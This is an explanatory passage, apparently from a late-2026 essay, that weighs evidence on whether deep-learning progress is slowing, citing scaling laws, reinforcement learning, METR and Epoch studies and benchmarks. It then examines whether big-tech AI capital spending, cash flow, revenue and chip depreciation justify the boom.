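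That weakens the argument from the million-fold example, which assumes that methods stay the same. But companies could use the law to forecast the effect of adding chips, and nobody has a comparable law for good ideas. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test ideas.

### The slowdown of 2024

People have already mistaken a temporary slowdown for a limit once. In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it impressed few people.

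The reports were broadly right about pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But companies had found another source of gains in reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI used it to build o1 and o3, "reasoning" models that write out their working at length before they answer.

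Kaplan compared the losses of these models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

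GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Most of the progress in 2024 and 2025 did not show up in the loss.

Pretraining also paused for practical reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000. It puts OpenAI's whole stock at around 500,000, and the company also needed chips to serve its users. Reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve the models while new data centres were being built. The article argues that scaling has not ended, because these two limits were temporary and together caused a pause in pretraining rather than a halt.

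### Arguments that the gains will run out

The best-known argument for a limit is that developers will run out of training data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would probably exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

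Developers have several ways to work around the shortage of data. They can choose and mix the text better, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from routine decisions such as how much code to include. They can also have models write new training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the last. Filtering avoids much of this problem when a computer can check the answer, for instance by running a program's tests. Filtering is much harder for a legal argument or a marketing plan, so the shortage may limit progress in those areas first.

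Reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem and learn from them only whether the final answer was right. OpenAI reportedly used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. On OpenAI's charts, this improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens for each answer. If that ratio held, matching the gain from ten times as many tokens would take about a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

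The first tenfold increases were affordable because this stage began as a small part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large, and even a rich company can't afford that many times.

The ratio comes from comparing very few models, though, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Companies can also reuse the computing that goes into long answers, by keeping the answers that pass a check and training the next model to reach them more directly. It's unclear how far this can go, and companies keep most of the relevant data secret. Of the arguments for a limit, this one still seems the hardest to dismiss from public evidence.

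In a later interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they do less well on problems unlike those in training. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He also suggested that companies tend to choose training problems that resemble the tests they will report, which would explain how a model can do brilliantly on tests and then make silly mistakes at work. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an "age of research".

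Sutskever used that phrase to describe which activity would bring the next gains, and he started a company to look for them, though people sometimes cite the phrase as an admission that deep learning has stalled. Kaplan's account of 2026 fits Sutskever's meaning quite well, since better methods mattered more than larger training runs.

Much the same problem affects a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society that hosted a debate on the coming "AI Winter" at its 1984 meeting. In its 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. The result is good evidence that specialists doubted the strongest claims for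 scaling, but little evidence that deep learning is near its limit, because a method could fall short of general intelligence and still improve for decades. The question was also only about scaling up current approaches, which researchers have kept changing.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that a language model will drift away from any correct answer because it produces one token after another. If each token has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. He also argues that it is hard to learn from text how objects behave. A four-year-old has learned this after about 16,000 waking hours, taking in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, which is about as much data as the largest models are trained on.

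The calculation assumes that errors are "unrecoverable", but reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, and a long proof that passes a computer check shows that errors need not accumulate as the formula predicts. The comparison with a child is a better argument, and slow progress in household robots has given it some support. But LeCun's remedy also uses neural networks. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which trains them to predict how the physical world will change. If he is right, companies that bet on language models would suffer, but deep learning would continue.

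### What happened in 2026

If these arguments are right, progress should get harder. The year 2026 was a good test of this because it brought new evidence from pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on open research problems.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. METR, which tests AI models and has no stake in selling them, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slight slowdown instead, because if compute grows by the same multiple every year, loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets slightly smaller.

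At the new rate, a loss of 0.88 would fall to about 0.72 in a year. With the 2020 exponent, compute alone could produce that drop only if it grew about 50-fold, or more if part of the loss can't be reduced. The exponent could differ for code, so 50 is only a rough guide. But no company increases its compute that fast, so better methods must have produced much of the improvement.

The change may be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written on the limits of scaling, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the chart may understate progress around 2024 and overstate the later acceleration. But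 that switch came long before February 2026, so it cannot explain a sudden change then. Microsoft has since tested its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens. Its loss was 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company has reached losses well below GPT-4's.

The more serious objection is that the jump was a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It attributes a smaller part to AI systems automating the work, though it says that AI has made meaningful design contributions to its most recent models. If that is right, the recent rate of progress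 is a poor guide to 2027, because a company can only catch up once. But it also means that the flat years before the jump were a failure of execution, so they are not good evidence of a ceiling.

The sevenfold acceleration in loss has not brought an equal acceleration in what models can do. On 5 December, METR published a note about why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

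METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the capability scores of the company's models were rising about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause, and its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could have sustained it for so long.

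According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

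One alternative explanation doesn't assume that AI is speeding up AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's made a similar change only in late 2025. So each company may have sped up once, for the same reason, at different times. If so, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new pace rather than keep accelerating. Steady progress at twice the old rate would fall short of the intelligence explosion some people expect, but it would still be far from a stall.

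The newest figures do not look like a stall either. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights, because each company tests on its own data.

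Results in mathematics are the most direct evidence on whether models generalise. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) mentions that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Rodriguez describes another problem that AI helped to settle after 87 years. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that solutions began arriving one after another once the company upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76.

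These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning only fills gaps between its training examples, which Marcus drew from his small networks in 1997. A model can't memorise a solution that nobody has found. The results fit Sutskever's version better. In mathematics a computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems and get reliable feedback. The same training may do much less for work where nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

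### Uneven and unreliable is not the same as finished

A method near a ceiling stops improving despite more compute and better ideas. A method is uneven when the same model does very well at one task and badly at another, and unreliable when it fails at a task it usually manages. Critics often cite unevenness as proof of a ceiling, but a model can fail half of its tasks while improving quickly, or pass nearly all of them and have stopped improving.

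The best evidence of unevenness comes from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have models check each other.

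Epoch's staff designed and graded the test and know exactly what they want from a report, so a customer with looser needs might be happier. Still, people do these tasks for pay, and a 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal test scores shows that an index can miss large differences in performance.

Users have noticed something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was uneven in a more ordinary way, setting a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index but scoring 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

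Benchmarks can overstate how well AI models write software. METR examined code changes by AI agents that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them (*Notes*, March 2026). Passing shows that the code runs correctly on the cases the tests cover, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the program and solves the right problem.

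METR's best-known chart has the same weakness. It rates each model by the length of the software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling about every five months. But the chart can no longer measure the best models precisely. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. This matters because, as *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports, investors study the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off.

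Marcus attacked the chart in 2025. He praised the care put into the tasks but thought it was a mistake to rate them by how long people take. He was especially scornful of people who used the chart to predict that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks longer than an hour (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). More than a year later, his doubts about extrapolating to messy work look justified, and Hong's results support them. His long-standing claim that deep learning needs to be combined with other methods is harder to judge, because today's agents run ordinary programs, search tools and proof checkers. Marcus can count that as a hybrid, while others see a neural network that has learned to use tools.

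In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues against the forecasts using data on actual use inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI handles in practice are much shorter than the chart and related forecasts imply. The gap was also widening between June and October 2026, because the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

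This seriously weakens forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, since the real-world figure is rising by Naam's own account. Staff may also hand over more ambitious work as the models improve, which would lower the success rate.

One set of results fits a partial ceiling. Epoch AI checked whether progress on four measures of capability had sped up when reasoning models arrived, and found that it had on three (Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*). It had not on the fourth, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress there may not have accelerated because reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This fits Sutskever's argument, which implies that gains will be fastest on tasks close to those the companies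 train on. However, WeirdML scores did keep rising along their earlier linear trend.

If reinforcement learning helps mainly where a computer can mark the answer, the danger for the industry is that models will improve quickly at mathematics and well-tested code while improving slowly at ordinary office judgement. Automatically marked tests would not reveal this, because they cover only the work where models are improving quickly, but Epoch's hand-graded tasks might. If the next two or three generations of models stayed near 82% on those tasks while their mathematics kept improving, the case for a limit on commercially important work would be much stronger than it is now.

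## Does spending on AI exceed what AI earns?

Companies can lose money on a technology that keeps improving, so the claim that they are overspending on AI needs its own evidence. Several companies' accounts show that they now spend more cash than they take in. Whether their data centres will earn that money back depends mostly on future sales.

### What the builders are spending

Four companies do most of the building. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, forecasts $195 billion to $205 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion. At the top of those ranges, the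 four would spend about $740 billion. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Banker's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект през 2026* (2026), so their spending would rise by about 80%.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also plans a significant increase. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 forecast from $175 billion. But CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft blamed its low spending in the September quarter on late deliveries from outside suppliers and said its plans had not changed.

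| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites the Financial Times for Amazon's quarterly figure. Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow over twelve months, which was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet had gone 22 years as a public company without a quarter of negative free cash flow until the second quarter of 2026. Meta had not had one since it listed its shares in 2012.

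Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports Reuters' totals from the accounts of these four companies and Oracle, another large builder of data centres, for the first nine months of 2026. Their operations generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. They still paid shareholders $50.6 billion, which had to come from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

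Builders spend before they earn, so negative free cash flow is weak evidence of waste. But it means they now rely partly on lenders and shareholders, who could change their minds before the data centres are finished.

### Cahn's arithmetic

In September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked how much revenue AI products would need to pay for the chips behind them. He started with sales at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which were then running at about $50 billion a year. He doubled that to $100 billion because each dollar spent on a chip needs roughly another dollar for energy and the rest of the data centre. He doubled it again, to $200 billion, because the companies that rent the chips and sell AI products have their own costs to cover and need a profit. Cahn generously guessed that AI was bringing in $75 billion, which left a gap of $125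 billion.

He repeated the calculation in June 2024. By then he expected Nvidia's sales to reach a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024, which meant AI sales of $600 billion would be needed to cover the spending. He raised his estimate of actual AI sales to $100 billion, but the gap grew to $500 billion.

The $200 billion is what one year's chips must bring in over their working lives, but Cahn compared it with a single year's sales. The comparison works if companies buy the same number of chips every year. Suppose each year's chips last five years and must bring in $200 billion in total, or $40 billion a year. After five years, companies are running five years' worth of chips, which together must bring in $200 billion a year. If purchases are growing fast, the sales needed this year are much lower than Cahn's figure, but the chips already bought add to the sales needed in later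 years.

The method also leaves out any profit for the owners of the data centres, so in that respect it understates the revenue AI needs to earn. Anyone can update it, which makes it useful. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, data-centre revenue is about $431 billion a year, which Cahn's two doublings raise to $1.7 trillion. The result is probably too high, because Nvidia's sales now include a lot of networking equipment, which Cahn's first doubling already covers. Nvidia was also expected to miss the 4 December deadline for filing the full quarterly report behind these figures, according to a Semafor story cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

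### What $740 billion has to earn

A more careful version starts from capital spending and includes a return for the owners. It works like a mortgage. If a company spends an amount C on equipment that lasts n years, and investors want a return of r a year, the equipment has to bring in the same sum every year:

annual sum = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

If C is $740 billion, r is 10% and n is three years, the formula gives about $298 billion a year. As a check, adding 10% to $740 billion gives $814 billion, and subtracting the first payment leaves $516 billion. Repeating these steps leaves $270 billion after the second year and almost nothing after the third.

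That sum is what remains after running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. If running costs take half of sales, the sales needed are twice as large:

| Working life of the assets | Needed each year after running costs | Sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $298 billion | about $600 billion |
| 5 years | $195 billion | about $390 billion |
| 8 years | $139 billion | about $280 billion |

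The assumed running costs matter nearly as much as the working life. If they were 30% of sales, the five-year figure would fall from $390 billion to about $280 billion; at 70%, it would rise to $650 billion.

Some of the spending is also not for AI. Amazon buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies run ordinary websites and software. If a fifth of the $740 billion had nothing to do with AI, the sales needed would fall by a fifth, from $390 billion to about $310 billion in the five-year case.

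Buildings also last much longer than chips. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in October 2025 that about 60% of its capital spending was going on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*. If all four companies divided their spending that way, and servers lasted five years and everything else twenty, the sales needed would be about $300 billion a year. At Microsoft, short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up 75% of capital spending in the September quarter, up from 66% in the three quarters before, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. If all four divided their spending as Microsoft does, the sales needed would be about $335 billion a year.

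These adjustments lower the annual sales needed to cover 2026 spending, but the companies also need sales to cover spending from other years. On the five-year assumption, the $410 billion spent in 2025 requires about $215 billion of sales a year, which brings the total for the two years to a little over $600 billion a year. If the four companies then kept spending $740 billion a year, after five years they would need nearly $2 trillion of sales a year to cover the five years of investment in use.

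### What AI companies sell

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest companies whose main business is selling AI models. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. People familiar with the company attributed much of the shortfall to the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

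The $50 billion figure also makes revenue look higher than it is. It adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, up roughly 50%, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Four quarters at that level would total about $40 billion.

OpenAI also spends much more than it earns. Its 2025 accounts, obtained by journalists and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar of sales. Close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI was still making steep operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. It has also committed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years,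 that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. OpenAI answers that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, but that would cover less than one year of those commitments.

Anthropic's numbers look very different. Its revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg's report in Fortune (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion, citing the securities filing Anthropic made before it sold shares to the public.

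The same filing shows a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, a figure that a critic could quote to great effect. But $21.9 billion of it was a change in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. When the company's value shoots up, the right to swap becomes worth more, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the building. In the first nine months of the year Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. (The company had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, about five times the loss of the year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).)

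Anthropic's compute is getting more expensive, though. The company earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, but only $1.72 in the third. It mostly blamed $5 billion of short-term compute rented at higher prices. As Sacra notes, the spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio doesn't measure how much Anthropic makes on each sale.

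Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used an example to explain how an AI company can report losses even when each of its models earns more than it cost to train. A company trains a model for $100 million, and the next year it earns $200 million from that model. In the same year it spends $1 billion training the next one. It reports a loss of $800 million, although the first model earned twice what it cost to train. If the second model then earns $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on a third, the loss is $8 billion.

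The argument correctly explains why losses can grow alongside sales, but it treats training as an investment that a company could stop making. If customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, training is closer to a running cost, like reporters' salaries at a newspaper. OpenAI's autumn sales suggest something similar. They surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September and stopped growing when its next model disappointed.

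### Cloud sales, advertising and double counting

Most of the builders earn their money back by renting out computers. In the third quarter Amazon's cloud business had sales of $46.0 billion, up 39%, Microsoft's Azure had $33.2 billion, up 48%, and Google Cloud had $30.7 billion, more than double the $15.2 billion of a year earlier. Their combined sales were about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or nearly $160 billion higher at an annual rate. On the five-year assumption the 2025 spending needed about $215 billion of sales a year, so growth in cloud sales alone would cover about three quarters of it. This is the best single number for the optimists, but it somewhat overstates the gain from AI, because not all cloud growth comes from AI and Google's figure now includes sales of its own AI chips and related systems.

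Google Cloud also has a $561 billion backlog of contracts that customers have signed but Google has not yet fulfilled. It expects more than 55% of that, or over $300 billion, to become revenue within 24 months. The value of a backlog depends on customers' ability to pay, and some of the industry's largest customers are AI companies that rely on investors' money.

Few companies report AI sales separately. Microsoft said in April that its AI products were bringing in $37 billion a year, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Amazon (2026) said in July that its AI business and its chip business had each passed $25 billion.

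Adding $50 billion for OpenAI, $68 billion for Anthropic (four times its third quarter), $37 billion for Microsoft and $25 billion for Amazon's AI business gives $180 billion a year. But the dates don't match, and some of the money is counted twice, since a customer's payment to an AI company becomes a cloud company's revenue when the AI company pays for its compute. Nvidia's $115.8 billion doesn't belong in the total because it is what other companies spent on building, which makes it a cost here.

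Even so, $180 billion is less than half of the $390 billion that the 2026 layer needs, and about 30% of what 2025 and 2026 need together. If sales doubled every year, they would close the gap for both years in less than two years. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's AI sales more than doubled, though such growth would seem implausible in most industries. But the equipment ages while sales catch up, and each new year of building raises the sales needed.

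The total also leaves out the large but unknown amount that Alphabet and Meta earn when AI improves their advertising. Meta has no cloud business, so nearly all of its return must come from better advertising. Its revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, as it showed 10% more ads and the price per ad rose 14%. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that growth came from the new data centres, and some of it would surely have happened anyway.

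AI can also reduce a company's existing sales. Google's search advertising grew more slowly than expected in the third quarter, which its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed to people using AI Mode more. AI Mode is a chatbot version of the search engine, and Google is still experimenting with ads on it. Alphabet's total advertising revenue fell $1.4 billion short of forecasts. A fair estimate of what AI earns would subtract such losses, unless Google would have lost those users to a rival's chatbot.

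### Why a race can lead to too much building

Competition gives companies a reason to overbuild even when they all judge the market correctly. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (which serves the world's central banks), models the AI boom as a contest. In its cautious baseline, AI investment is about 1.5 times the "socially efficient level", the amount that would be best for society as a whole.

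A much simpler contest than the one in the paper shows the mechanism. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $10 billion, each has a 50% chance. If one firm raises its spending to $20 billion, its chance rises to two thirds, a gain worth about $17 billion for an extra $10 billion. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep raising their spending until each spends $25 billion. With four firms, the combined total rises to $75 billion. Most of the extra money goes toward beating rivals, which can benefit a single firm but not the firms as a group, because the market is still worth $100 billion.

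If the paper's ratio applied to the $740 billion planned for 2026, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion and the excess about $250 billion. The estimate of spending rises to about three times the efficient level if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. Extra data centres then mainly push prices down.

The 50% is an estimate from a model that the economists calibrated with company accounts and disclosed deals. It depends on their assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. If several companies end up with similar AI models and similar market shares, winning is worth less and the incentive to overspend is weaker. A company could also spend far more than is socially efficient and still profit because it won, while the losers paid for much of the waste.

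The paper also concludes that only a strong payoff from the technology can keep the boom going, and that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust. These are its economists' views, not necessarily the bank's. But the bank's own annual report, published in June, also compared the AI boom to earlier investment booms that ended with "an eventual reversal in investment", followed by recessions, as Fortune (2026) reports. The bank calculated that the five largest builders would spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026, and that this spending was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow.

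### How long does a chip last?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the builders' profits are overstated because of how they account for depreciation. When a company buys a machine, it spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the machine. A longer expected life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit.

If a company spends $100 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years, it reports an expense of $16.7 billion a year. Over three years, the expense is $33.3 billion a year. Choosing six years therefore adds $16.7 billion to profit in each of the first three years. But if the chips are worthless after three years, the company must write off the $50 billion still on its books at once.

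In November 2025 Burry accused the large technology companies of overstating the useful lives of their chips, which he said go out of date in two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long, and that chips it introduced in 2020 were still heavily used. Michael Intrator, the head of the neocloud CoreWeave, said that his company's 2020 chips were all booked, and that when a contract for a batch of 2022 chips expired, it rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

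The companies disagree about how long their servers will remain useful. In early 2025 Meta raised the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, and 75% of that, about $34 billion, went on short-lived assets. At that pace, it would spend about $136 billion on them in a year. The annual expense would be about $23 billion if that sum were spread over six years, and about $45 billion if spread over three. The difference of $23 billion is roughly 15% of Microsoft's current annual rate of profit, and somewhat less after tax. For a single year's purchases, that is large enough to mislead investors but far too small to turn Microsoft's profits into losses.

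The effect builds up while purchases keep growing. If spending levelled off, it would eventually vanish, because six years of chips depreciated at one sixth of their cost a year produce the same annual expense as three years of chips depreciated at one third. So Burry's complaint matters most during a boom, when profits look best and investors pay most attention to them.

Depreciation doesn't affect cash, which leaves the company when it pays for the chips. In the third quarter, Amazon had its highest operating margin ever, with operating income of $28.1 billion, but its free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion. An investor who doubts the depreciation schedule can look at cash flow instead, and the builders' cash flow is much weaker than their profits.

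Chips rarely wear out within three years, but they lose value as newer chips do the same work with less electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply may therefore earn more by replacing its old chips. Customers still rent old chips while compute is scarce, but if supply catches up with demand, they will stop renting the oldest ones first. Intrator's example is therefore good evidence about the 2025 shortage but weak evidence about a market with spare capacity. The three-year and six-year estimates of a chip's useful life are partly forecasts of demand, so the dispute over depreciation depends on Burry's other argument.

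### Is the demand real?

Burry also calls the rush to buy chips a "false demand signal". According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, he argued on Substack that current orders will create far more infrastructure than anyone will need in a few years. He expects compute to become a cheap commodity available to everyone, as internet access did, which would erode the advantage of companies like Anthropic. The Indian Express (2026) also quotes him as saying that "true end demand is ridiculously small" and that dealers fund almost all of Nvidia's customers.

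The claim about funding is too strong. The five largest builders generated $542.9 billion of cash from their operations in nine months, mostly from advertising, shopping and software, not from Nvidia. Anthropic's operations also brought in more cash than they used. But OpenAI fits Burry's description better, because it buys compute with money raised from investors, including Nvidia. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia and two other chip makers, so even the richest buyers are turning to this kind of circular financing.

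The usual reply is that the data centres are full. After Microsoft's results in October, Jesse Cohen, an analyst at Investing.com, said that "demand still exceeds supply". Alphabet is renting capacity from other companies' clouds, even though this lowers its margins. Anthropic's $5 billion of spending on expensive short-term compute is stronger evidence than either, because a company would be unlikely to pay a premium for compute it could easily get elsewhere.

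Full data centres show that the chips are in use today, but Burry's prediction is about a few years from now. A shortage can also make demand look higher than it is, because buyers who expect to wait a year for chips order early and order extra. Some of the chips are used for training, which AI companies pay for in the hope of later sales. If investors stopped funding it, that demand would disappear even if customers used AI as much as before.

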